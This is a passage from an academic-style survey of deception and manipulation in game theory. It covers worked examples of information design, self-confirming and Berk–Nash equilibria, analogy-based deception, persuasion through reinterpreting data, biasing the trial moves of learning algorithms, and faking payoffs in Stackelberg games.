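| | First firm invited first | Second firm invited first | Neither invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Bad state | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

The first firm counts on company only when its invitation comes second, so its expected gain is

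1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 5 − 1/6 × 7 − 1/12 × 4 = 0.

The second firm's is

1/3 × 4 + 1/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 5 − 1/12 × 8 = 0.

Both sums are exactly zero, so both firms strictly gain if the manipulator invites them slightly less often in the bad state. He can therefore bring the average number of investors as close to 1.5 as he likes.

Adding the two firms' conditions together shows that he cannot do better. When both invest in the good state, their gains add up to 6 whichever comes first (2 + 4 or 5 + 1). The good state arises half the time, so it contributes at most 3 on average. In the bad state, two investors together lose 12 and a lone investor loses 7 or 8, so the loss is at least 6 per investor. The average gain of 3 can therefore offset the losses of at most half an investor on average across both states, in addition to the average of one investor from the good state.

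The result connects to the Kajii–Morris test. If both firms learned publicly that the manipulator had decided to invite them, they would put the probability of the good state at 2/3. The first firm would then invest if it thought the second was at least 1/3 likely to invest, and the second would invest if it thought the first was at least 2/3 likely to. These probabilities add up to exactly 1, the point at which investing stops being risk-dominant. The manipulator can mix bad cases in with good ones only up to that point.

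### The private signals

The manipulator sends each firm a number rather than actually inviting the firms in turn. When he wants no investment, he announces publicly that the state is bad. Otherwise he draws a whole number from a very spread-out distribution, puts the firms in a random order as above, and sends each firm the sum of the number and its place in the order. A firm that receives 8 knows that the other has received 7 or 9, but not which. In a small fraction of good-state cases, he instead sends both firms the number 1.

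A firm that receives 1 is almost certain that the state is good, so it invests whatever the other does. A firm that receives 2 therefore knows that the other will invest if it received 1. It faces almost exactly the same odds as in the imaginary invitations, where accepting is worthwhile even if only the earlier firm accepts. So it invests, and by the same reasoning so does a firm that receives 3, 4 or any higher number. Investing is the only rationalizable action for every firm with a number. The induction that kept the generals from attacking now leads the firms to invest, as the manipulator wants, even though they know exactly how he produces the signals.

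Like the mail game, this scheme depends on players carrying out a long induction and trusting each other to do the same. The manipulator also needs the firms to keep their numbers private. Morris and colleagues prove that if players might share signals in whatever way hurts him most, he can do no better than a public signal. He must then make the first firm willing to invest alone, which requires a 7/9 probability of the good state. By the limit on persuasion described earlier, he can raise the firms' belief that high at most 0.5 ÷ (7/9), or about 64%, of the time. He can therefore guarantee an average of only about 1.29 investors.

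The manipulator also aims for a different outcome when he can't choose the equilibrium. When he could, he sometimes had the first firm invest alone because its costs were lower. In the worst-case solution, the firms always act together. Morris and colleagues prove that this holds generally in coordination games with a potential if the players are not too different and the manipulator doesn't strongly prefer partial participation. Under these conditions, he groups all the states in which the potential favours joint action with as many other states as the average potential allows, starting with those that lower it least relative to their benefit to him. Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, turn this into a simple procedure that scores the states, sorts them and picks a cutoff. In their simulations of vaccination and technology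 adoption, designs based on players choosing the best equilibrium had higher predicted welfare than could be relied on.

### Signals released over time

The gap between 1.9 and 1.5 arises in a game that the firms play once. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2023) shows that a manipulator can close such gaps when he can keep releasing information and players can revise their choices. In the paper's model, a large population of identical players choose between two actions, and each can switch only at random moments. Everyone sees how many players are taking each action, and every signal is public.

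The manipulator stays silent while players move towards his preferred action. If too few do so, he releases a signal that will probably make everyone slightly more optimistic about that action but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. Bayes plausibility allows such a signal. For example, if players give the favourable state a probability of 0.60, a signal can raise it to 0.61 with probability 20/21 and lower it to 0.40 with probability 1/21.

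Suppose players' beliefs are one small step below the threshold at which the manipulator's preferred action is best whatever others do. If people started to abandon that action, a signal would follow and very probably push beliefs over the threshold, and everyone choosing afterwards would take the action. A player who chooses now is stuck with her choice for a while and wants to match those later players, so she takes it too. If beliefs are two steps below the threshold, a signal would probably raise them to one step below, where everyone takes the action, so players take it at two steps below as well. Koh and colleagues repeat this argument until it covers every belief at which the action would be worthwhile if everyone else were going to take it. At all those beliefs, the manipulator's worst equilibrium is the same as the best one.

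If players are too pessimistic even for that, he must give them real information. His best policy is an immediate signal that is as likely as possible to lift beliefs just above the lower threshold, much as the prosecutor lifted the judge's belief to 0.5.

In the model with a very large population, the manipulator never has to send the signals that sustain the equilibrium, because players' expectation that he would send them is enough. The paper's title refers to the "Fed put", investors' belief that the US central bank will step in to stop a market slump, which works like insurance. The manipulator also has no reason to abandon his policy. Even after his bad news, players still find the action worthwhile if others take it, so he can recover from it and loses nothing by sending the signal when the policy calls for it.

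Unlike the numbered messages, this method doesn't need secrecy, and players don't weaken it by pooling what they know. It works only if players respond to each other's expected future choices, can see what the population is doing, and believe that the promised signals will be accurate. Koh and colleagues also assume identical payoffs, so their result does not show that the two firms, with their different costs and single decision, could be brought back to 1.9. Each signal must move beliefs by Bayes' rule, so the manipulator needs a source of evidence that players trust, and being able to produce messages easily doesn't give him one.

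## The view that play can settle on false beliefs

In Koh and colleagues' model, players stick to an equilibrium because of signals they expect but never see. Their expectation is correct, but if it were false, they would behave the same way and nothing would correct them. So an equilibrium can be self-enforcing, and even dynamically stable, while some of the beliefs behind it are wrong. A manipulator who brings players to such an equilibrium can stop sending messages, because the players' own experience will keep them there.

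### Beliefs that nobody tests

The standard account of this idea is Fudenberg and Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs match everything that happens in play. Players may still be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they are right about those responses too.

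*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example from economic policy. A government chooses high or low inflation, and consumers see the choice and then bring about high or low unemployment. The government gets 2 points if unemployment is low and another point if inflation is low. Consumers would choose low unemployment either way, but the government wrongly believes that low inflation would lead to high unemployment.

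| Policy | Payoff the government expects | Payoff it would really get |
|---|---|---|
| High inflation | 2 | 2 |
| Low inflation | 1 | 3 |

The government therefore keeps inflation high and gets exactly the 2 points it expected. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since the government would gain by switching, but it will never find that out while it keeps inflation high.

People who falsely believe an action will benefit them tend to find out, because they try it and see what happens. But if they falsely believe it will harm them, they can go on believing so indefinitely, because they avoid the action. A manipulator may therefore mislead people for longer with false warnings than with false promises.

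Small experiments don't always correct false beliefs. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's examples, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. When only one country stops, investors take all their money to the other, so economic welfare in the country that stopped falls to 0. Welfare in a country that grants monopolies is at least 3, so economists who study these episodes conclude that monopolies are worth keeping. Their data are accurate but reinforce a mistake, because if both countries stopped together, investors would have nowhere better to go and welfare would be 4 in each.

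Players can sometimes correct such a belief by reasoning. A government that knew what consumers wanted could work out that they would choose low unemployment. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, use players' information about each other's payoffs to narrow the concept of self-confirming equilibrium. A manipulator who wanted to keep inflation high would then also have to mislead the government about consumers' preferences.

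Some laboratory evidence suggests that untested beliefs cost players money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum such as $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* reports that in one set of experiments, players lost about 34 cents a game because responders knowingly turned money down, and about 63 cents because proposers asked for too much or too little, a mistake they could have discovered only by trying other demands. However, each person played only ten times, so these figures don't show how long such mistakes would last.

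### Which false beliefs survive experimentation

People who care only about today's payoff have no reason to test a belief that seems to serve them well, but people who will face the same choice many times do, because they can use what they learn in every later round. In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), Fudenberg and Levine ask which false beliefs survive among very patient rational learners.

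Suppose a society teaches its children that lightning strikes criminals dead. Young people with long lives ahead of them will commit a few crimes to see what happens. They will find that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else, and the belief will die out.

The Babylonian Code of Hammurabi relied on a different superstition. Someone accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he drowned, the accuser got his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. In Fudenberg and Levine's simplified version, guilt has no effect on who drowns, but accusers believe that the innocent never do, so they accuse only the guilty. Young people who experiment with crime face truthful accusers and learn that it leaves them worse off. An accuser could learn the truth about the river only by accusing an innocent person. But crime is rare, so she seldom gets to accuse anyone and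 would have little use for the discovery, and even a very patient accuser may never test the belief.

Patient learners find out what happens when they themselves depart from normal play, so in the long run they reach a Nash equilibrium. But they may never correct mistaken beliefs about what would happen after two departures, such as a crime followed by a false accusation. A manipulator's lie is therefore safest from correction when it concerns a situation that arises only after someone else has departed from normal play.

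Players can also get evidence by accident. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* notes that American inflation was sometimes low by chance, which gave policymakers some information about what low inflation would do. It cites work by the economist Thomas Sargent and colleagues, whose learning model helps explain how the Federal Reserve eventually brought inflation down and why that took so long.

### Wrong models that fit the data

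More data lead to the truth only if the truth is among the possibilities a player considers. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, review what happens when it isn't. They measure how badly a model fits by its relative entropy. If action a leads to outcome Y with true probability q(Y | a), and model θ gives that outcome probability q_θ(Y | a), the relative entropy is

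K(θ, a) = E[log(q(Y | a) / q_θ(Y | a))],

where the average E uses the true probabilities. K is zero if the model's predictions are exactly right, and it is large if the model gives low probability to things that often happen. With enough data, a Bayesian ends up believing only in the models with the lowest K. Someone who tosses a fair coin but thinks the chance of heads must be 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% will become certain that it is 60%.

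Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016. In this equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their belief. That belief gives weight only to the models they consider that have the lowest average Kullback–Leibler divergence (K), given how people actually play. Actions determine what data players see, so each player's actions and beliefs must support each other. If play converges to a single action, that action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

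One of their examples concerns an overconfident worker, and the numbers here are added for illustration. His output is (ability + effort) × return, plus random noise. An effort of e costs him e²/2, so he chooses an effort equal to what he believes the return is. His true ability is 1 and the true return is 4, but a flatterer has convinced him that his ability is 4. In equilibrium, he believes that the return is 2 and makes an effort of 2. His output averages (1 + 2) × 4 = 12, which matches the (4 + 2) × 2 = 12 he expects. After the cost of effort, he is left with 10 on average. If he knew the truth, he would make an effort of 4 and be left with 12.

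Experimenting may not correct his mistake. If he tries an effort of 4, his output averages 20, not the 16 he expected. Because he never questions his belief about his ability, he concludes that the return must be 2.5 and settles on an effort of 2.5. He now expects an output of 16.25 but averages 14, so he lowers his estimate of the return again. If he keeps revising it to fit his latest results, he ends up back at an effort of 2. He would do better to ignore his theory and compare his net payoff at each level of effort.

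If he compared several levels of effort at once, he would also notice that no single return fits all his results. Esponda and Pouzo's framework rules this out by assuming that players never doubt their model, though they acknowledge that many people know their models are only approximations. But noticing a poor fit may not be enough to eliminate a wrong model. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2020) studies successive generations in which models spread if they lead to actions with higher payoffs. A wrong model can persist against a rival that fits the data better if the rival leads people to choose actions with lower payoffs.

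A wrong model can also prevent play from settling. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one. He considers only demand curves that are flatter than the true one. After a long spell at the low price, he believes he could sell 10 units at the high price, which would bring in 100 instead of 68. After a long spell at the high price, he concludes that the low one is better. The only equilibrium is a long-run average in which he charges the high price one time in 36.

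### Lumping situations together

Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, argues that people in complex environments can't collect enough evidence to correct every possible mistake, so they rely on coarse statistics about how others behave across many situations. Ettinger and Jehiel (2010), in *A Theory of Deception*, show how a manipulator can exploit this reliance even when the statistics are correct.

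Their working paper, *Towards a theory of deception* (2005), uses the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose half the people Ann meets are honest and always look her in the eye. The rest are manipulative and find eye contact slightly unpleasant, so they make the effort only in the 10% of encounters where she has something to give them. Ann knows how often each kind of person makes eye contact overall, but doesn't keep separate figures for encounters where something is at stake. When someone looks her in the eye, she puts the probability that they are honest at

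0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%.

This is right on average across all her encounters. But when she has something to give, everyone makes eye contact, so the true figure is 50%.

Here manipulation works best when opportunities for it are rare. If Ann gives people what they want only when she is at least 75% sure they are honest, eye contact stops working once more than a third of encounters give people something to gain. Manipulative people would then make eye contact so often that even her coarse statistics would reflect it.

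A manipulator can also build trust by behaving well at first. In the working paper's main example, Ann plays the following game twice against the same opponent. The table shows what the opponent wins and Ann loses, and omits a third action that the opponent never uses in equilibrium.

| | Ann chooses left | Ann chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent chooses up | 5 | 3 |
| Opponent chooses down | 0 | 7 |

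If Ann randomized correctly, she would lose only about 7.8 on average over the two rounds, whatever her opponent did. Half of her possible opponents are simple players, who always choose up. The other half are manipulators, who choose up in the first round and down in the second. Ann knows that simple players always choose up and that manipulators choose up half the time, but she doesn't know how manipulators' choices differ between rounds.

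In the first round, Ann expects up with probability 3/4, so she chooses left and loses 5. She then reasons that a simple player is twice as likely as a manipulator to choose up, and raises the probability that she faces a simple player from 1/2 to 2/3. But she has learned nothing, because both kinds of opponent choose up in the first round. She now expects up with probability 5/6, so she chooses right. A manipulator chooses down and wins 7, for a total of 12. Ann's average loss against the two kinds of opponent is 10.

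Separate records for each round would be enough to protect her, but people may not keep them. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) studied a game in which some participants could profit from lying at one key moment. About 25% of the time, these participants told the truth until that moment and then lied, which earned more than any other strategy participants used. Most listeners who had not yet caught a lie weren't cautious at the key moment. Ettinger and Jehiel can account for these results by assuming that three-quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely.

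### When false payoffs leave play unchanged

Hypergame theory also offers a way to tell whether players will notice a mistake. Cheng, Chen and Hong (2021), in *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework*, distinguish strategic stability, where no player wants to change strategy, from cognitive stability, where no player has reason to doubt their understanding of the game. A hypergame Nash equilibrium, where play is an equilibrium of the game as each player sees it, is stable in both senses.

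Suppose Ann and Bob are playing Red–Red in the Red–Blue game, and a manipulator persuades Ann that Blue pays 900 instead of 800. Red–Red still pays her 1000, so she keeps choosing Red. Bob behaves as she expects, and she never discovers the mistake. If she believed that Blue paid 1050, she would switch, receive 800 and find out that she had been misled. In this game, a false belief about Blue's payoff doesn't change play or get noticed as long as the payoff Ann imagines is below 1000. Believing that Blue pays 900 still makes the equilibrium more fragile, because Ann now needs to be 90% sure that Bob will choose Red, up from 80%. A manipulator could plant this belief long before trying to make her doubt Bob.

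Cheng and colleagues apply this test to a defender who divides resources among several targets and attackers who misjudge their own payoffs. They derive conditions under which the equilibrium is a hypergame Nash equilibrium, and estimate how much misperception the defender can safely ignore. If the defender chooses the attackers' misperceptions, stability also requires that he not want to change them.

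### How the cost of deception affects cooperation

All these models take as given who can deceive whom. In Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), people's preferences and their ability to deceive evolve together. Greater sophistication directly lowers a person's payoff, but gives them some chance of hiding their preferences and intended actions from a less sophisticated opponent. When deception fails, or when both people are equally sophisticated, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium based on those preferences. Types that earn higher payoffs become more common.

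Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games, only outcomes that maximize the players' combined payoff can be stable. In any other outcome, newcomers could recognize each other and cooperate better among themselves while behaving like everyone else towards outsiders. If players have an action that can hold an opponent below the efficient payoff, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This is the payoff a player gives up to be more sophisticated, divided by the chance that the added sophistication deceives the least sophisticated players, at the level of sophistication where this ratio is lowest.

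Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 and exploiting a cooperator gives 4, so the gain from deviating is 1. If sophistication has a cost of 0.6 and deceives naive players half the time, its effective cost is 1.2 and cooperation is stable. If the cost falls to 0.3, the effective cost falls to 0.6. Cooperation is then no longer stable, and neither is any other outcome, because only efficient outcomes can be stable.

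Outcomes that are both efficient and Nash equilibria remain stable however easy deception becomes, because nobody gains by deviating from them. This result is more hopeful for equilibria like Red–Red than that of the Kajii–Morris test. But it assumes that equally sophisticated people can see each other's preferences, which is doubtful where preferences are easy to fake.

Some special games can have stable populations in which deception continues. In rock-paper-scissors, Heller and Mohlin find one where more sophisticated players regularly deceive and beat less sophisticated ones. These wins only make up for the payoff the winners lose by being more sophisticated, so the less sophisticated players survive.

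### Persuading people with data they already have

Bayes plausibility, which requires beliefs after a signal to average to the prior, limits a manipulator only if the listener correctly understands how the signals arise. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a manipulator who offers a new interpretation of data the listener already has, without adding any information. Of the interpretations she has heard, the listener adopts the one that makes the data most likely, given her prior.

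In their example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially considers every success rate equally likely. The same rate in fact applies to all five startups, which implies a 57% chance that the next one will succeed. The entrepreneur tells her that things changed after the first two, so only the last three count, which implies an 80% chance. The observed record has a probability of 1.7% under the true interpretation and 8.3% under the entrepreneur's, so the investor believes him.

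An example with two past startups shows how this gets around Bayes plausibility. Suppose the entrepreneur can claim that only the more recent one counts.

| Record | How often it occurs | Correct forecast | Forecast after the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 1/3 | 75% | 75% |
| Success, failure | 1/6 | 50% | 50% |
| Failure, success | 1/6 | 50% | 67% |
| Failure, failure | 1/3 | 25% | 25% |

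He makes the claim only after a failure followed by a success. The investor accepts it because his interpretation gives that record a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/6 under the true interpretation. After two failures, the same claim would raise her forecast to 33%, but she would reject it because it would fit the record less well than the true interpretation. Correct forecasts average 50%, which is her prior, but his pitches raise her average forecast to about 53%.

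The need to fit the data limits how far the persuader can shift beliefs. An interpretation that fits well makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data shouldn't change beliefs much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could use a single successful free throw to persuade people that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time.

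Hearing the truth only partly protects the investor, because she knows the correct interpretation throughout and still abandons it. More data can make her easier to mislead, because a longer record gives the entrepreneur more points at which to claim that everything changed. Data protect her if they allow only one interpretation.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners can't think of interpretations themselves, don't discount interpretations from biased sources, and don't consider that the manipulator saw the data before choosing an interpretation. A listener who knew that this entrepreneur made the same pitch after every such record would ignore it, as Ann ignores someone who earns a commission on Blue. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold qualitatively if listeners require interpretations from more biased sources to fit the data better.

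In Aina's *Tailored Stories*, the manipulator offers one or more interpretations of possible events and doesn't need to know which of them the listener has observed. His main difficulty may then be finding persuasive interpretations. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats this difficulty as computational, whether a person or a machine does the search. Cheaper computation would therefore help a manipulator in a way that free messages alone would not.

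The decision-maker in Ispano's *The perils of a coherent narrative* (2023) applies a stricter test. She accepts an interpretation of upcoming news only if it correctly predicts how often each kind of news arrives. The entrepreneur's claim fails this test, because it implies that a quarter of entrepreneurs with two startups fail and then succeed, when only a sixth do. An investor could see this from the records of many entrepreneurs, but not from his record alone. If the entrepreneur must commit, before the news arrives, to a single interpretation that passes the test, the investor's beliefs will again average out to her prior. They may not if he can wait to see the news before choosing one.

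## Deceiving players that learn or model their opponent

The entrepreneur reinterpreted a record that the investor already had. When a player learns from how others behave, a manipulator can shape the record itself through his actions. If the player instead predicts the manipulator's behavior from his motives, he can lie about his motives.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study players who expect an opponent's future behavior to resemble his past behavior. In a version of one of their examples, Bob shows heads or tails each round. Ann can guess which he will show, winning 1 from Bob if she is right and losing 1 to him if she is wrong, or sit out for a tiny reward. She assumes he picks each face with fixed odds, so she guesses whichever he has shown more often and sits out when the counts are equal. Bob alternates, starting with heads.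 Whenever he has shown heads once more than tails, Ann guesses heads and he shows tails, so he wins 1 every other round. If he had announced fixed odds and kept to them, he could not have expected to win anything.

Ahmadi and colleagues call the difference the deception bonus. It is zero if the victim has an action that is best whatever the manipulator does. In games with random payoffs, they found a much larger average bonus when one player's gain was the other's loss than when the players' payoffs were unrelated. Against a victim who remembers everything, no efficient algorithm for planning the deception can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible payoff in every game, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Finding the best deception is manageable when the manipulator has few actions or the victim has a short memory.

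### Copying a learner's trial moves

Many learning algorithms make small trial changes to their own action and move in the direction that seems to improve the result, without predicting what the opponent will do. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) analyses what happens when a rival can detect these trial changes.

Suppose Ann and Bob each choose a number, x₁ for her and x₂ for him, and want to minimize their costs:

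J₁ = x₁²/2 − x₁x₂/2 − x₁

J₂ = x₂²/2 − x₁x₂/2 − x₂

Neither Ann nor Bob knows the cost formulas. Each round, Ann tosses a coin to decide whether to play a small amount δ above or below her current number. If her cost tends to be lower when she goes up, she raises her number. Over many rounds, she estimates the slope of her cost with respect to her own number, ∇₁J₁ = x₁ − x₂/2 − 1. Bob estimates ∇₂J₂ = x₂ − x₁/2 − 1 in the same way. If they experiment independently, they settle close to the point where both slopes are zero. This is the Nash equilibrium (2, 2), where each has a cost of −2, meaning a profit of 2.

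Suppose Bob learns how Ann's coin has landed before he acts. He keeps running his own experiments, but also adds her trial move, scaled by a factor c, to his number. Let c be 0.2 and δ be 0.1. Ignoring Bob's own trial moves, which average out, he plays 2.02 when Ann tries 2.1 and 1.98 when she tries 1.9. Her cost is −2.016 when she tries 2.1 and −1.976 when she tries 1.9, so she concludes that raising her number would save her 0.2 per unit. The saving actually comes from Bob's increase, because a small increase in her number would save her nothing if Bob's number stayed fixed.

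In general, apart from a small error that shrinks with δ, Ann's average estimate is

∇₁J₁ + c·Γᵀ∇₂J₁.

∇₂J₁ is the effect of Bob's action on Ann's cost, and Γ measures how closely his signal tracks her trial moves. When actions have several components, Γ is a matrix and Γᵀ is its transpose. In this example, Γ is a single number, equal to 1 if his signal is accurate on average. If he detected only three-quarters of her moves, Γ would be 0.75, and he could make up for that by raising c. Noise in his signal doesn't matter as long as it is unrelated to her moves. The bias remains no matter how small her trial moves are or how long she experiments.

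In the example, ∇₂J₁ is −x₁/2, so learning now settles where

0.9x₁ − x₂/2 − 1 = 0 and x₂ − x₁/2 − 1 = 0,

which is at about (2.31, 2.15). This is a deceptive Nash equilibrium, the point to which learning converges when one player secretly biases what another learns. Bob's action is a best response to Ann's, but hers is not a best response to his, since she would do better with 2.08. In a self-confirming equilibrium, false beliefs survive because nobody tests them. Ann tests hers every round, but Bob interferes with each test.

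Learning is certain to converge if

γ − |c|·L₁₂·‖Γ‖ > 0.

The number γ measures how strongly the original game draws learners towards its equilibrium. Let G(x) list both players' own-action slopes at the action pair x. A game is strongly monotone if, for some positive γ and any two pairs x and y, the inner product of G(x) − G(y) with x − y is at least γ‖x − y‖². L₁₂ limits how fast ∇₂J₁ can change as the players move. Both γ and L₁₂ are 0.5 in the example, so any c between −1 and 1 is safe. The condition is stricter than necessary here, since the equilibrium remains stable for positive c up to 1.5.

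Tang and colleagues prove that, when the condition holds, the players end up within a distance proportional to δ of the deceptive equilibrium. They also prove that the players approach it at the same rate, up to a constant factor, as honest learners approach the true equilibrium. The deceptive equilibrium is therefore dynamically stable. If someone disturbs play, Ann's own learning takes her back to the wrong action.

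### Who gains from the deception

Deception lowers Bob's cost from −2 to −2.32 in this example, but it also lowers Ann's, from −2 to −2.13. When she raises her number, he responds by raising his, which helps her. If she could commit to a number and let him respond, she would choose 3, which is where a c of 0.5 would take her. The deception pushes her far enough past 3 to leave her worse off than at the start only when c exceeds 0.75.

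The original paper on these equilibria, *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* by Tang, Javed and colleagues (2024), has an example in which the victim loses. Two firms sell a total of 100 units, which cost 30 each to make. Buyers prefer the first firm's product, and the second firm sells five units for each unit of money its price is below the first's. Both firms make small wave-like changes to their prices and observe how their profits change. The second firm knows the frequency of the first firm's price changes, so it can copy them. It also adjusts c automatically, without needing to know anything about demand, until its profit reaches a target of 1000. The table gives the results for four values of c, calculated from the paper's formulas.

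| c | Victim's price | Manipulator's price | Victim's profit | Manipulator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 1000 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 889 | 889 |
| 0.79 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1000 |

The victim learns to overprice because its rival raises its own price a little each time the victim tries a higher one, so the victim loses fewer customers than it otherwise would. As in the first example, the victim gains as long as c is below 0.75. Tang and colleagues call this benevolent deception. The victim loses in the published case only because the manipulator's target is so high. Buyers always lose, since both prices rise.

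In this market the manipulator could reach any profit by bringing c close enough to 1.5. But the closer c gets to 1.5, the smaller the range of starting prices from which learning converges. In other games, too high a target can make learning unstable, leaving the manipulator with no equilibrium to exploit. The paper also covers the case where both firms copy each other's trial moves. They reach profits of 1200 and 1800, at prices that work out at about 70 and 56, so deceiving each other has much the same effect as agreeing to raise prices.

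The victim fares worse when the two players share limited resources. In the 2026 paper's simulation, each player's costs rise as the other uses more. The manipulator detects 75% of the victim's trial moves, sets c at 0.8, and leads the victim to use less of both resources. The manipulator's cost falls by about 1.15, while the paper's figures imply that the victim's rises by about 0.8. Even mild deception hurts the victim in this game. The victim would gain by committing to use more, because the manipulator would then use less.

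### When a learner is immune

Tang and colleagues prove that Bob cannot shift the equilibrium if Γᵀ∇₂J₁ is zero there. They also prove that if it is not zero, and the equilibrium is not at the edge of the range of possible actions, even a very small c will move play.

One way to meet the condition is to make Γ zero, so that Bob learns nothing from his signal about Ann's current trial move. Ann can do this without knowing whether anyone is deceiving her. In the paper's simulations, play returned close to the true equilibrium when the manipulator's signal arrived one round late, when the victim secretly reversed half of the trial moves after they had leaked, and when the victim drew new trial moves after the leak.

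The expression can also be zero because a small change in Bob's action would not affect Ann's cost at the equilibrium. Suppose we add x₂ to her cost in the first example, so that she pays an extra 1 for every unit Bob chooses. This doesn't change how either player's cost varies with their own action, so the Nash equilibrium is still (2, 2). But ∇₂J₁ is now 1 − x₁/2, which is zero when x₁ is 2, so copying her trial moves no longer has any effect. Payments like this don't affect an ordinary equilibrium analysis, but they can determine whether a learner is vulnerable. They are an unreliable defence because the terms have to cancel exactly. The 2024 paper finds that no choice of parameters makes its two-firm market immune.

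To profit from deception, the manipulator must also care what the victim does. If Ann's action had no effect on Bob's cost at the equilibrium, shifting it slightly would bring him no immediate benefit.

The main practical limit is that the manipulator needs a leak, although successive papers have relaxed this requirement. In the 2024 work, the manipulator had to know the frequency of a regular wave. *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* by Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025) covers random trial moves, but requires the manipulator to measure them in real time. In the 2026 paper, a noisy, intermittent signal is enough if it reaches the manipulator before that round's costs are settled.

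The 2026 convergence proof covers two players, but the bias can be calculated the same way for more. *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) extends the price example to any number of firms and shows that a single manipulator preserves stability if the absolute value of c is less than 1. *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play* (Abdelgalil, Krstic and Poveda, 2026) finds similar effects among agents that can move only in certain directions, such as wheeled robots.

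Strong monotonicity is more restrictive because it allows only one Nash equilibrium. The 2026 theorem therefore doesn't apply to games like Red–Blue, where players must work out which of two equilibria to expect. The victim must also never suspect anything, since a suspicious learner could use the defences above. The evidence so far consists of proofs and simulations, with no documented case of one real pricing algorithm deceiving another this way.

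### Faking one's own payoffs

A player who reasons about her opponent's motives can be vulnerable even if she leaks nothing. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a manipulator who spreads false information about his own payoffs. In the paper's example, Ann chooses U or D while Bob chooses L or R. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob chooses L | Bob chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses U | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
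| Ann chooses D | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob gains only if he chooses L while Ann chooses U, but if she expects L, she chooses D. In every Nash equilibrium, Ann chooses D, Bob chooses L at least half the time, and he gets 0. The paper mistakenly gives D–L, where Bob always chooses L, as the only equilibrium.

Now suppose Ann knows her own payoffs but has only heard about Bob's. Bob spreads the false story that he gets 1 from R and 0 from L, whatever she does. A rational player with those payoffs would choose R, so Ann chooses U. Bob then chooses L and gets 5, while she gets 0.

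To find his best lie, Bob needs to consider only one for each of his actions, even though he could claim infinitely many sets of payoffs. Ann assumes he is rational, so if the payoffs he claims make one action strictly better than all his others whatever she does, she will expect him to take it, and the exact numbers don't matter. For each lie, Bob works out how she would respond and how he could exploit her response. If he pretends to prefer L, Ann chooses D and he gets 0, whereas pretending to prefer R gets him 5.

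In a game with several stages, Bob can repeat this calculation for each stage, starting from the last. McMahan and colleagues prove that the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Their algorithm finds the best lie of this kind. A lie that led Ann to expect Bob to randomize might sometimes do better, but would be harder to find.

Almost every standard equilibrium concept assumes that rational players avoid any action that is always worse than another, and so exposes Ann to this attack. She could ignore the story and toss a coin between U and D, which guarantees her 0.5 on average but still lets Bob get 2.5.

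The attack also depends heavily on her trusting the story. If she realized that Bob would spread it even with his true payoffs, it would be cheap talk and she would have no reason to change her mind. In a repeated game, Bob would expose the lie the first time he played L. The multi-stage model avoids this problem by assuming that her strategy depends only on the current stage and situation, so she can't respond to his earlier moves.

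### Lies that fit the manipulator's behaviour

Bob can deceive a more observant player if he behaves as though the lie were true. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. The leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs and learns about them from his responses, so the follower can mislead the leader by responding as if he had different payoffs. The paper shows that he can compute the best payoffs to imitate in polynomial time.

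In the game above, suppose Ann can commit in advance to choosing U with some probability. Bob acts as if he only wants to lower her payoff, choosing R if she favours D and L if she favours U. Her best commitment is then to choose U and D half the time each. If he responds to that with L, he gets 2.5 on average, half of what the one-off lie would bring him. But his behaviour is always consistent with the payoffs he is imitating, so Ann can't discover the deception however long she watches him.

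Letting the leader lie too doesn't necessarily help her. According to *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022), if both players first announce their payoffs and either can lie, there is an equilibrium in which the leader reports truthfully and the follower tells the lie that benefits him most.

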